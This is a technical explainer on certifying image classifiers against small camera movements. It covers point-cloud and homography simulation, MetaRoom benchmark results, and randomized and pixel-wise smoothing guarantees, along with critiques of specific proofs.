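The rule works only if the points lie close enough together. In MetaRoom, Hu and colleagues' dataset of simulated indoor scenes, the full point clouds have a spacing of 2.5 mm. The test camera has a focal length of 386 pixels, produces images of 160 × 90 pixels and stands 2.8 m from the middle of the room. At that distance, neighbouring points land about a third of a pixel apart, so a pixel on a surface facing the camera receives about eight points. On a surface closer than 97 cm, the points would land more than a pixel apart, and some pixels would receive no point or show the colour of something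 behind the surface.

A single pixel from this camera shows what happens during a movement. The pixel is in column 100 and covers horizontal positions from 100 up to 101. A dark box 2.8 m away has its right edge at position 100.6, so it fills 60% of the pixel, and a pale wall behind it fills the rest. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the box has a brightness of 0.1 and the wall 0.9. The nearest point in the pixel belongs to the box, so the model gives the pixel a brightness of 0.1.

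As the camera moves right, the box shifts left by about 0.14 pixels per millimetre. For the first 4.3 mm, at least one point of the box remains in the pixel, and the brightness stays at exactly 0.1. Then the last of these points crosses into column 99, leaving only wall points in the pixel, and the brightness jumps to 0.9.

A pixel on a real sensor averages the light over its whole area, so it would instead brighten steadily from 0.42 to 0.9 over the same 4.3 mm. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, acknowledge that z-buffering may differ from real imaging. For each pixel and each point, they define a "consistent camera motion interval", the range of movements over which that point determines the pixel's colour. The brightness is constant within each interval and jumps only between intervals, so images taken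 at sufficiently small steps contain every value the pixel can have. Their guarantee, which a later section explains, depends on this.

Durand and colleagues avoid most of the jumps by tracing each pixel of the new image back to its place in the original and blending the four pixels around that place. Each pixel's brightness then follows a curve as the camera moves, although the curve can bend sharply. In their traffic sign example, one pixel turns from black to white, then grey, as the yaw grows from 0 to 10°.

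### Which movements a test allows

A claim that a network tolerates camera movement depends on the set of movements behind it. The simplest set contains movements along or around one axis, with the other five numbers fixed at zero. For yaw with a radius of 1°, it contains every angle from −1° to 1°. A joint set lets all six numbers vary together. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, use a six-dimensional box:

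|θ1|, |θ2|, |θ3| ≤ δrot and |tx|, |ty|, |tz| ≤ δtrans

The box needs separate limits for rotation and translation because radians and metres have no common scale. Its corners are further from its centre than its sides are, so the total rotation can exceed δrot.

A classifier can pass the one-axis test for every axis and still fail the joint test. Suppose it fails once an object 10 m away has shifted by 15 pixels. With the example camera from the first section, a 10 cm shift to the right and a 0.57° yaw to the right each move the object by 10 pixels, so the classifier passes both tests. When the camera makes both movements at once, the object moves by 20 pixels and the classifier fails.

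Researchers still prefer one-axis sets, mainly because they need far fewer images. Trying 100 values on each axis separately takes 600 images per scene, while trying every combination takes 100⁶, or a trillion. Ranges also differ from paper to paper. Hu and colleagues use symmetric ranges such as −2.5° to 2.5°, whereas Durand and colleagues test from 0 to 5°. Both ranges are 5° wide, but the second extends twice as far from the original pose.

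A worst-case test requires the model's answer to stay correct for every camera movement in the set. Hu and colleagues' 2024 paper, for example, treats camera movement as an attack that succeeds if an opponent finds a single pose that fools the classifier. A randomized test instead draws poses from a probability distribution and counts the failures.

Random draws can miss failures. If a network fails in a thousandth of the allowed poses, 100 random draws have a less than 10% chance of hitting at least one of them. Whether such rare failures matter depends on how the camera moves. A vibrating camera that takes 30 images a second, each from a new random pose, would reach a failing pose about every 33 seconds. If a mechanic refits a camera in a random pose, the chance of a failing pose is only one in a thousand, but the camera would then stay in that pose.

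*A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* compares random draws with a directed search. It scales and shifts the image from each camera on a car separately, by up to 10%. The directed search repeatedly divides the range of values and concentrates on the parts where the detector does worst. Both methods had up to 2,000 attempts per frame. A standard detector matched 38.4 objects per frame on unchanged images, 19.6 under the worst random draw and 14.4 under the directed search. With a different image network inside the detector, the numbers were 36.4, 10.8 and 7.2. These are averages over only five frames. Even the random figures come from the worst of many draws, so a typical random disturbance would do less damage.

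Huang and colleagues add a guarantee to the random version. They draw one camera pose for each of n trial runs of a robot policy and measure how far the policy's movements deviate from those it would have made with the camera in its proper place. They sort the deviations from smallest to largest and use one near the top as the limit. With 99 runs and a target of 95%, this is the 95th deviation. A new run with a newly drawn pose has at least a 95% probability of staying within the limit. The guarantee does not restrict how large the deviation can be in the remaining 5% of runs. It also requires camera poses in use to follow the same distribution as those in the trials. Huang and colleagues draw poses uniformly from the box, which is convenient where nobody has measured how far cameras on working robots move.

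### Why a limit on pixel changes fits badly

The usual noise limit from the first section defines an ℓ∞ ball around the original image, with a radius ε equal to the most that any pixel may change. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Both belong to the family of ℓp balls, which suit sensor noise and require no knowledge of the 3D scene. Many verification programs accept them.

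An ℓ∞ ball has to be impractically large to cover camera movement. In the example above, a movement of 4.3 mm changed a pixel by 0.8, so the ball needs a radius of at least 0.8 to include the new image. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large. Every brightness between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the ball around any image contains a plain grey picture. The classifier then can't have a guarantee for both a stop sign and a speed limit sign, because it would have to give the grey picture both labels.

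Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of how far a camera has moved. Suppose a black image of 160 × 90 pixels has one white vertical line, a single pixel wide. If the line moves sideways by one pixel, 180 pixels change between black and white, and the ℓ2 distance is √180, or about 13.4. The distance is the same if the line moves by 50 pixels. Brightening the entire original image by 0.11, with no movement, also produces about the same distance.

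A more precise description gives each pixel its own range of values. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks, describes a task of this kind based on MetaRoom. The organisers project a dense point cloud for all camera positions within a radius and record the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The range is narrow for a pixel in the middle of a plain wall and wide for one at the edge of an object.

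These ranges still allow the pixels to vary independently. Suppose a vertical edge crosses all 90 rows of an image, and a small camera movement shifts it by one pixel, so that one pixel in each row can be either dark or pale. The movement shifts the whole edge together, but the ranges allow each row to change separately, which gives 2⁹⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁷. A proof has to cover all of them, although nearly all are ragged edges that no camera pose could produce.

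The contest uses very small movements, and its report gives a shift of 0.00001 m and a rotation of 0.00025° as examples. If its 56-pixel-wide images show the same field of view as the original MetaRoom images, this rotation shifts the scene by less than a thousandth of a pixel. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the task and gives each pixel a range of values. Durand and colleagues preserve more of the connection between pixels by making the limits of each range depend on the camera movement. A later section covers this method with the proofs.

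### How two movements combine

A camera often moves more than once. A bracket may slip and then vibrate around its new position, for instance, and a method that adds random movements to an already displaced camera also combines two movements. Let P0, P1 and P2 be the coordinates of one fixed scene point as measured from the original camera, after the first movement and after the second. Then

P0 = R1 P1 + t1

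P1 = R2 P2 + t2

Putting the second line into the first gives

P0 = R1 R2 P2 + (t1 + R1 t2)

For two movements in a row, the combined rotation is R1 R2 and the combined shift is t1 + R1 t2. R1 multiplies t2 because the camera makes its second shift along its own axes, which the first movement has already turned. A camera that turns right by 90° and then moves forward by 1 m ends up 1 m to the right of where it began. If it moves forward first and then turns, it ends up 1 m ahead.

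For movements along or around a single axis, the formula reduces to addition. A shift of 3 cm to the right followed by another of 4 cm is a shift of 7 cm, and two yaws of 1° make a yaw of 2°. Rotations around different axes do not add this way, and their order matters. A pitch of 1° followed by a yaw of 1° differs from the reverse order by a roll of about 0.017°, which moves a point 500 pixels from the image centre by 0.15 pixels. If both rotations are 10°, the same point moves by about 15 pixels.

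When movements combine rotation and translation, their shifts do not generally add. In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues correctly derive the combined shift as t1 + R1 t2, but then state that for rotation around a fixed axis, the combined movement is α1 + α2. The angles do add in that case, but the shifts add only if R1 t2 equals t2, which requires either no rotation in the first movement or a second shift along the rotation axis.

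If a camera yaws by 2.5° and then moves forward 10 cm, it ends up about 10 cm ahead of its original position and 4.4 mm to the right. Simply adding the two motions misses the sideways shift. For an object 2.8 m away, this causes an error of 0.6 pixels in the MetaRoom camera, which is enough to change which point determines a pixel's colour.

The error affects part of Hu and colleagues' guarantee for classifiers that average their predictions over random camera movements, which the next section explains. Their theorem allows translation together with rotation around a fixed axis, but its proof relies on the addition rule, so the proof has a gap for most movements that combine the two. All of the paper's certified results concern one axis at a time, and the addition rule is correct for those.

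The gap disappears if the random shifts have the same spread in every direction, because the formula rotates each random shift t2 by the fixed rotation R1, which then leaves the distribution of shifts unchanged. The spread only needs to be equal in the directions perpendicular to the rotation axis. In their separate one-axis tests, Hu and colleagues used a spread of 5 cm for sideways and vertical shifts and 10 cm for forward shifts. A mixed test with these values would satisfy the condition for roll but not for pitch or yaw.

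The same algebra describes a camera that turns around a pivot in its bracket and not around its own centre. If the pivot lies at position c relative to the camera, the turn also shifts the camera by

t = c − R c

If the camera turns about a pivot 5 cm to its side, a yaw of 1° also shifts it by about 0.9 mm. One angle therefore determines all six numbers that describe the movement. The poses that a loose bracket allows form a curve inside the six-dimensional box, and sampling along this curve takes far fewer test images than sampling the whole box.

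The inverse of a movement with rotation R and shift t has rotation R⁻¹ and shift −R⁻¹t. Reversing the signs of all six numbers is not enough to undo the movement, for the same reason that mixed movements cannot be combined by adding their numbers.

### Flat surfaces and pure rotation

The point-cloud model requires a 3D record of the scene, which testers often lack. For a flat surface such as a traffic sign, a road or a runway, one photograph and the position of the surface are enough. Durand and colleagues use the standard formula for this case. Their R and t convert coordinates from the old camera to the new one, so a point P has new coordinates P′ = RP + t. Hu and colleagues use R and t for the opposite conversion.

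All points on a flat surface satisfy nᵀP + d = 0, where n is a direction of length one at right angles to the surface and the size of d is the distance from the camera to the plane. For these points, −nᵀP/d equals 1, and multiplying t by 1 changes nothing. Hence

P′ = RP + t · (−nᵀP/d) = (R − tnᵀ/d) P

The unknown depth has disappeared from the conversion. Adding K⁻¹ on the right, to turn a pixel into a ray, and K on the left, to turn the new ray into a pixel, gives the homography

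H = K (R − tnᵀ/d) K⁻¹

Multiplying (u, v, 1) by H gives three numbers. Dividing the first two by the third gives the new pixel position. The shift t appears in H only as t/d, so moving the camera 10 cm in front of a sign 10 m away changes the image of the sign exactly as moving it 20 cm does for a sign twice as large and twice as far away.

Durand and colleagues assume that the surface is flat, that nothing passes in front of it as the viewpoint changes, and that software has already removed the lens distortion. They also assume that both images come from the same camera, so K stays the same. The camera must not lie in the plane of the surface, since d would then be zero.

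The road provides a useful example. Let the example camera look straight ahead from a height of 1.5 m. When it moves 10 cm to the right, a road marking 100 pixels below the horizon shifts left by 6.7 pixels and one 300 pixels below it shifts by 20. The horizon stays in place. The movement shears the picture of the road, as when someone pushes the top of a deck of cards sideways. When the camera drops by 10 cm, the road picture shrinks towards the horizon by one fifteenth, so the lower marking rises by 20 pixels. A forward movement of 10 cm is more complicated: the lower marking moves down by 6 pixels and the upper one by only 0.7. No combination of stretching, shearing and shifting the whole picture reproduces this. (In Durand and colleagues' list of special cases, the written-out pixel position for a sideways movement divides the vertical image centre by the focal length. Their matrix for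 the same case divides it by the camera height, which is correct.)

How much a real scene can depart from flatness depends mostly on its distance from the camera. Suppose the back of a vehicle is 20 m away and some of its parts lie 1 m further back. If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, treating the vehicle as flat misplaces those parts by about a quarter of a pixel. But if a camera looking down on a table from 40 cm above moves just 1 cm sideways, the flat model misplaces the top of a 10 cm tall object by 8 pixels.

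When the camera only rotates, t is zero and the term with n and d vanishes, leaving H = KRK⁻¹. The shape of the scene doesn't matter in this case, because points on the same ray still share a ray after the rotation. For example, a near point P and a far point 5P move to RP and 5RP. Dividing by depth removes the factor of 5, so both points still land on the same pixel.

A real bracket never turns a camera exactly around the camera's centre, so the camera also shifts, but on a car this shift has a tiny effect on the image. In the pivot example, one degree of yaw comes with a 0.9 mm shift. The shift moves the image of an object 10 m away by less than a tenth of a pixel, while the rotation moves it by 17.5 pixels. A tester can therefore simulate a slipped camera bracket quite accurately by applying KRK⁻¹ to ordinary driving photographs, except in the strip at the border that the original photograph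 doesn't cover.

### Other ways to imitate a moved camera

Many experiments use neither a point cloud nor the full homography. The alternatives range from a complete simulation of the scene to changing a few numbers in a calibration file:

| Method | What it requires | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting a point cloud | Dense coloured 3D points and K | All six movements, parallax, hidden surfaces | Averaging of light within a pixel, changing reflections |
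| Rendering in a simulator | A 3D model with materials and lighting | All six movements, parallax, hidden surfaces, reflections | Differences between the simulated and the real scene |
| Rendering a learned 3D scene | Many photographs from known poses | All six movements, with real textures | Surfaces absent from the photographs, errors in the reconstruction |
| Homography | One image, K and, for translation, the position of the plane | Any movement in front of a flat surface, rotation in any scene | Parallax, hidden surfaces, content beyond the border |
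| Shifting, rotating or scaling the flat image | One image | Roll, and roughly a small pitch or yaw | Parallax, perspective, content beyond the border |
| Changing only the stored extrinsics | A system that uses them | The mismatch between calculated and actual positions | Any change in the image |
| Applying a blur kernel | One image | Smearing along one direction | The lasting change of viewpoint, differences in blur across the image |

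Learned 3D scenes combine real appearance with free camera movement. One common type, the Gaussian splat, represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs, whose positions and shapes a program adjusts until they reproduce photographs of it. Rendering such a scene usually produces one image for one camera pose. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes limits on all the images from a continuous range of poses. One of the main difficulties is sorting the blobs by depth, because their order can change within the range. The method ran 2 to 14 times as fast as the only earlier one, which handles scenes made of surface meshes. Its limits apply to the learned scene, so any error in the reconstruction carries over to them.

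Shifting and rotating the flat image takes so little computation that it can be done on every frame of a long experiment. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this to the images given to robot policies, to simulate camera misalignment, vibration and pose drift. In its comparison with other methods, it shifts the image by 15% of its size or rotates it by 20°. Apart from the corners, the rotated image matches what a camera rolled by 20° would record. The shift is harder to interpret because it could represent a yaw or a sideways movement. With the example camera's image reduced to 224 pixels, 15% is 34 pixels, which corresponds to a yaw of about 16°. A camera 40 cm from the objects would have to move sideways by 11 or 12 cm to produce the same shift, and objects at other distances would shift by different amounts. Either movement is much larger than vibration or gradual drift would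 normally cause. *STRONG-VLA* also crops the image and enlarges the remaining part, which imitates a longer focal length, not a different pose.

Changing the stored extrinsics isolates the geometric error. To match a physical movement α, an experimenter has to combine the correct stored pose with the inverse of α. For example, if a camera yaws 1° to the right while its stored pose stays the same, reproducing the mismatch with the original images requires turning the stored pose 1° to the left. Turning it to the right produces an error of the same size in the opposite direction. This mistake makes little difference in tests with random errors drawn equally from both sides, but it would spoil a comparison with a real bracket that slipped in a known direction.

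A blur kernel is a small grid of weights used to replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The bird's-eye-view framework uses kernels 5 to 11 pixels wide. For the example camera, a smear of 9 pixels corresponds to a turn of about half a degree during the exposure. The same kernel applies to the whole image, so the blur is uniform, which matches a quick pitch or yaw fairly well near the image centre. A single kernel cannot smear the corners and leave the centre sharp, as a roll would, or smear near objects more than far ones, as a sideways movement would. A simulator can reproduce both effects by averaging images from several poses along the camera's path.

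## Image classifiers under small camera movements, and guarantees by random sampling

An image classifier doesn't store the camera's pose, so moving the camera can cause errors only by changing the image. This makes classifiers the simplest systems for measuring the effect of camera movement, and Hu and colleagues chose them for the first guarantees.

In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained 12 network designs to name the main object in single frames from YouTube clips, then tested them on neighbouring frames. The networks sometimes got one frame right and the next one wrong, although a person could barely see the difference. Noise tests at the time typically let each pixel change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, but fewer than 0.01% of the frame pairs with such an error stayed within that limit. Passing a noise test was therefore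 weak evidence that a network would also get the next frame right.

Objects and lighting also change between video frames, so these errors can't all be attributed to camera movement. However, Gu and colleagues found that networks that tolerated small shifts of a flat image better also tolerated the changes between neighbouring frames better (correlation 0.97). Newer and larger networks still have the problem. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined vision foundation models, which engineers pretrain once and reuse for many tasks. A small camera movement barely changed the features a model computed from the image around some viewpoints, but changed them a lot around others.

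### MetaRoom and the grid search

Testing the effect of camera movement alone requires a still scene and exact control over the camera. Hu and colleagues built MetaRoom for this purpose in 2022, in the Webots robot simulator. It contains 20 objects, including an apple, a wine glass, a laptop and a football, each placed alone on a small table in the middle of a room. The room must be 6 m by 6 m, as stated in the paper's appendix, because the test cameras stand 2.8 m from the middle. They would be outside the 3 m by 3 m room described in the main text.

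The test set has 120 poses, six directions for each object. The training images come from 500 poses between 2.3 and 2.9 m away. Hu and colleagues kept the training angles at least 15° from every test angle, so that a network could not succeed by memorising the test views. They trained two standard designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have 18 and 50 layers. Some networks received ordinary training, while others were also trained on images from randomly displaced cameras, which is called motion augmentation.

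The grid search moves the camera along or around one axis and tries 100 poses within the perturbation radius. The empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly at all 100. Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. Hu and colleagues used a grid because earlier research had found that gradients work no better for this kind of change, where the error rises and falls irregularly. With a single axis, 100 poses cover the range densely. Over 10 cm, neighbouring poses are about a millimetre apart, which shifts the object by 0.14 pixels.

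### How much accuracy the classifiers lost

A ResNet-50 trained with motion augmentation correctly classified 88.3% of the test images (106 of 120) when the camera did not move, but only 63.3% (76 of 120) when it could move up to 5 cm to either side. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 46.7%. The table gives the results for all six movements and shows how each affects an object 2.8 m from the camera in an image 160 pixels wide.

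| Largest movement | Effect on the object's image | Ordinary training | With motion augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm sideways (Tx) | Shifts 7 px | 71.7% → 46.7% | 88.3% → 63.3% |
| 5 cm up or down (Ty) | Shifts 7 px | 81.7% → 67.4% | 91.7% → 84.2% |
| 10 cm forward or back (Tz) | Grows or shrinks by under 4% | 70.8% → 51.7% | 87.5% → 77.5% |
| 2.5° pitch (Rx) | Shifts 17 px | 76.7% → 46.7% | 92.5% → 85.0% |
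| 2.5° yaw (Ry) | Shifts 17 px | 80.0% → 60.0% | 97.5% → 93.3% |
| 7° roll (Rz) | Turns by 7° | 78.3% → 55.8% | 93.3% → 86.7% |

These are worst-case figures, so the classifier would be correct more than 63.3% of the time for a random camera pose within 5 cm.

After ordinary training, pitch caused the largest loss, at 30 points, followed by sideways movement at 25. Yaw caused a loss of only 20 points, although it shifts the object as far as pitch does. Motion augmentation reduced the loss from pitch to 7.5 points and the loss from yaw to about 4, but left the loss from sideways movement at 25. Hu and colleagues observe more generally that augmentation helps more against rotation than against translation. Adding displaced views to the training data therefore may not solve the problem on every axis.

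Small differences in the table are weak evidence, since a single image changes a score by 0.8 points. After ordinary training, the scores for an unmoved camera also range from 70.8% to 81.7%, although the axis should not matter when the camera has not moved. Hu and colleagues don't explain this spread. It may come from separate training runs, in which case chance alone could produce differences of ten points between rows. The losses of 30 points for pitch and 25 for sideways movement are too large to dismiss as chance.

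### The same test on a robot arm

Hu and colleagues repeated the test with a real camera on the hand of a Kinova Gen3 arm. The camera viewed six objects with simple shapes, such as a star and a trapezoid, from 35 to 45 cm away. A ResNet-50 was trained on 2,500 images of each object, without motion augmentation. The test used 19 poses per object, or 114 in all. For each pose and axis, it used ten images with the camera shifted by up to 1.25 cm or rotated by up to 2.5°.

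Accuracy was 83.3% with the camera still. It fell to 74.6% under yaw, 76.3% under sideways shifts, 77.1% under pitch, 78.1% under vertical shifts, 79.8% under forward shifts and 82.5% under roll. At a distance of 40 cm, a yaw of 2.5° displaces the image as much as a sideways shift of 1.75 cm, so the rotations were slightly larger disturbances than the shifts in this test.

The losses are much smaller than in the simulated room. The arm had only six objects to tell apart, and ten poses give fewer chances of finding an error than 100. The experiment confirms that moving a real camera by about a centimetre can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in a workshop with more varied objects.

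### Averaging over random poses

If a network is right from most poses and wrong from a few, a vote over many poses should hide the few failures. Camera motion smoothing turns this into a method with a provable limit. Take any classifier and draw a random camera movement ε from a bell curve centred on zero with spread σ. Compute the image from the displaced pose, record the classifier's probabilities for each label, and repeat. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest average:

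q(y) = average over ε of p(y | image after movement ε)

g = the label y with the largest q(y)

Suppose the best label has an average probability of at least pA and every other label has at most pB. The smoothed classifier then keeps its answer for every camera movement α along that axis with

|α| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645. With pA = 0.95, pB = 0.05 and a spread of 10 cm, the radius is 5 · (1.645 + 1.645), or about 16.4 cm.

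*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that "a small shift cannot change a distribution much". The exact radius comes from the worst case, because the proof assumes nothing about the classifier. For a camera about to move right, the worst case is that the 5% of random movements that produce a wrong label all lie to the far right, beyond 16.4 cm. When the camera moves 10 cm to the right, the bell curve of random movements shifts with it, and the region of wrong labels starts only 6.4 cm from the curve's centre. The correct label's share drops from 95% to 74%, but it still wins. At 16.4 cm its share falls to 50%, and another label may tie with it. Real classifiers rarely fail in this pattern, so most would keep giving the correct label under larger movements.

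The formula comes from research on pixel noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved it for random noise added to an image, and showed that no larger radius follows from the same probabilities. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the method to the harder case of rotating and shifting flat pictures. They had to account for the interpolation and rounding of pixels in each rotation, which mean that two successive rotations of a digital picture do not exactly equal a single larger one. Hu and colleagues avoid this error by computing every view directly from the point cloud. Along one axis, a fixed movement followed by a random one is then a random movement around a new centre, as the proof requires.

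### From 1,000 random views to a certificate

Averaging over infinitely many poses is impossible, so pA must be estimated from a sample. Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 random movements per test image and calculated a conservative lower limit for pA with 99% confidence. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the same kind of formula with confidence limits in place of the exact probabilities.

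In the main results, the spread σ equals the radius under test, so a certificate requires pA to be above 84.1% if all the remaining probability could belong to one other label. With 1,000 samples, the correct label needs about 870 votes for this. Even 1,000 votes out of 1,000 prove only that pA is above 99.5%, which limits the radius to about 2.6 times the spread. A larger spread allows a larger radius, but it also exposes the classifier to more distant poses, where it makes more mistakes.

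Certified accuracy is the proportion of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and for which the calculated radius is large enough. The next table shows certified accuracy for ResNet-50 with motion augmentation, alongside the grid search results for the same smoothed classifier.

| Largest movement | No movement | Correct at all 100 poses | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm sideways (Tx) | 86.7% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
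| 5 cm up or down (Ty) | 94.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| 10 cm forward or back (Tz) | 86.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 2.5° pitch (Rx) | 94.2% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 2.5° yaw (Ry) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| 7° roll (Rz) | 95.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% |

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues report certifying 81.7% of the images (98 of 120) for camera movements within 10 cm along the depth axis. The grid search found no failure in 99 images, so only one passed the search without being certified. For sideways movement, there were 11 such images. The 10 cm range is less demanding than it sounds, because at a distance of 2.8 m, moving that far along the depth axis changes the object's size in the image by less than 4%.

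Besides providing certificates, smoothing raised the share of images classified correctly at all 100 poses of sideways movement from 63.3% to 80.0%, though it lowered accuracy on unmoved images by 1.6 points. Motion augmentation also matters, since a smoothed ResNet-50 trained without it reached a certified accuracy of only 50.8% for sideways movement and 55.8% for movement along the depth axis.

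Smoothing did little in the robot-arm experiment. Hu and colleagues averaged over ten random poses, with a spread of 0.625 cm or 1.25°, and report higher accuracy on every axis. Out of 114 images, however, smoothing added only three or four correctly classified images for each of the three shifts, one each for yaw and roll, and none for pitch (77.1% and 77.2% both correspond to 88 images). They issued no certificates in this experiment, so all the guarantees come from the simulated room.

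### What the guarantee demands

The certificate covers every pose within the radius, including untested ones. The 99% refers to the sampling, because in up to 1% of cases the random draw may favour the classifier so much that the calculated pA is too high and the certificate is wrong. Over 120 test images, about one false certificate would be unsurprising. For this reason, Durand and colleagues call probabilistic guarantees weaker than formal ones. A factory that tests a classifier once could easily reduce the risk by raising the confidence level, since going from 99% to 99.9% requires only a slightly higher share of votes.

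A bigger restriction is that every certified result concerns one axis. For shifts in several directions at once, the theorem makes the movements share a budget:

√((tx/σx)² + (ty/σy)² + (tz/σz)²) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With the probabilities from the example, the right-hand side is 1.645. Suppose the spread is 10 cm forward and 5 cm sideways. Each movement is divided by its spread and the results add as squares, so a forward movement of 10 cm leaves room for about 6.5 cm sideways. The formula applies only if the sampling varies all three shifts together, and the classifier has to handle the combined disturbance. The six certified accuracies in the table are not a substitute for testing this.

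The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. The smoothed classifier needs images from many poses around the camera's current one to give a single answer. The robot arm collected these images by moving its hand, but a car at speed cannot shift its front camera 10 cm back and forth 1,000 times before classifying a sign.

It could in principle compute the extra views from a stored point cloud, but the computation needs the camera's current pose, and the guarantee is meant to cover a camera whose pose is uncertain. The point cloud would also have to include the object that the classifier is supposed to identify. Camera motion smoothing is therefore best suited to measuring, in a laboratory, how stable a classifier is in a known scene.

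Even in the 6 m room, covering the walls, floor and ceiling at a spacing of 2.5 mm takes about 26 million points. To save time, Hu and colleagues thinned the point clouds before computing the random views, and their appendix gives the new spacing as about 13.5 mm. At 2.8 m from the camera, neighbouring points would then land almost two pixels apart and leave gaps in the image. If the reported spacing is right, the certificates apply to sparser images than a camera would record.

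### Adding noise to pixels instead

In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed pixel-wise smoothing to avoid what they call "camera shaking". Their classifier takes one image, adds random noise to its pixels many times, and averages the predictions. In use, it needs only that image and no point cloud, which removes the main obstacle to running it on a robot.

The price is a more roundabout proof. Noise on the pixels directly protects only against changes in pixel values. If the image changes by less than

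r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

in ℓ2 distance, the answer stays the same. Here σ is the spread of the noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. To cover a range of camera movements, the method goes through these steps:

1. Divide the range into many small steps and compute the image at each pose.
2. Estimate pA and pB for each of these images by adding noise, and keep the smallest resulting r.
3. Measure how much each image differs from the next one.
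4. Issue a certificate if every image that could occur between two neighbouring poses is within r of one of them.

The last step covers the images that lie between neighbouring computed images. It relies on the intervals of constant colour from the previous section. If the camera moves less than the shortest interval between two computed images, each pixel in an intermediate image has the value it has in one of those two. Suppose ten pixels change between the two images, all by the same amount. If four of them have changed at some point in between, the intermediate image differs from the first image in four pixels and from the second in six. At least one of the two computed images always differs from the intermediate one in at most half of the changed pixels. The ℓ2 distance from an intermediate image to the nearer computed image is therefore at most 1/√2 times the distance between the two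 computed images.

This condition is strict. If one pixel jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 in all three colour channels, the distance between the two images is √(3 · 0.8²), or 1.39, and dividing by √2 gives 0.98. With noise of spread 0.5 and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, r is only 0.82, so this one pixel prevents a certificate. A spread of 0.75 would raise r to 1.23 if the probabilities stayed the same, but stronger noise makes the classifier less sure. Both effects appear in the experiments, where certified accuracy for sideways movement within 5 mm was zero at a spread of 0.25, 19.2% at 0.5 and 11.7% at 0.75.

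### Three variants and their cost

The three variants of pixel-wise smoothing differ in how they find a safe step length. PwS calculates it from the full point cloud. PwS-L uses an upper limit on how fast any point can move across the image, which is easier to obtain but gives shorter steps. PwS-OF needs only the points visible in one view, which a stereo or depth camera can supply. It assumes that anything the movement uncovers lies behind a surface already visible near the same place in the image. The single view determines only the step length. Checking the condition still means comparing the images at all the poses, so someone has to render or take them.

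The table compares the methods under camera movement along the depth axis. The certified accuracies for the three variants were achieved with a denoiser, a pretrained image-generating network that removes most of the noise before classification. The frame counts are for a radius of 10 mm.

| Method | Frames per test image | Certified within 10 mm | Certified within 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion smoothing | 10,000 | 49.1% | 47.5% |
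| PwS | 3,500 | 39.2% | 30.0% |
| PwS-L | 5,100 | 39.2% | 29.2% |
| PwS-OF | 5,900 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

The method in the 2024 paper certifies 39.2% of the images using 35% of the frames. That is 80% of what camera motion smoothing achieved in the same comparison, and the abstract's "approximately 80% certified accuracy" with 30% of the frames refers to this relative figure. Without the denoiser, PwS certified 22.3%.

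The comparison also puts camera motion smoothing at a disadvantage. In 2022 the method had certified 81.7% within 10 cm, a radius ten times as large. The results differ because of the classifiers. For the 2024 tests, Hu and colleagues used the same networks for both methods and trained them to withstand pixel noise, which camera motion smoothing never adds. They describe its score as an upper bound, but the bound applies only to these networks. PwS without the denoiser certified 14.2% within 10 cm.

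The saving in frames also depends on the baseline. Camera motion smoothing used 10,000 random views per image in the 2024 comparison, but 1,000 in the 2022 certificates. If the correct label gets 90% of the votes, cutting the sample from 10,000 to 1,000 shrinks the certified radius by only about 6%. With 1,000 views, camera motion smoothing would need fewer frames than PwS, which uses 3,500. PwS also needs more frames as the range grows. Its 3,500 frames cover 20 mm in steps of less than 6 micrometres, so a radius of 10 cm, which spans 20 cm, would take 35,000 frames at the same step length.

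PwS has a clearer advantage in time. It took an average of 173 seconds to certify one image, against 2,086 for camera motion smoothing with 10,000 views. PwS-L took 280 seconds and PwS-OF 480. These times are for the versions without the denoiser, so they correspond to the 22.3% result, not the 39.2%. The denoiser would add to them, because it runs an image-generating network on every noisy copy.

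Noise also makes the classifier less accurate. With a spread of 0.75 and no denoiser, the smoothed ResNet-50 recognised only 30.8% of the objects when the camera had not moved. A classifier this inaccurate would be of no use on a robot, even if its answers were stable.

The theorem guarantees a valid certificate only if the steps are shorter than the shortest interval of any pixel, but the implementation uses a step length that meets this condition for more than 99% of the pixels, not all of them. In an image of 160 × 90 pixels, up to 144 pixels could therefore take a third colour between two poses without the proof accounting for it. The example with one pixel shows that even a few such pixels could matter. Hu and colleagues justify their choice by showing that certified accuracy levels off as the number of steps grows. This makes a large error less likely, but the theorem's condition is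 still not met for every pixel.

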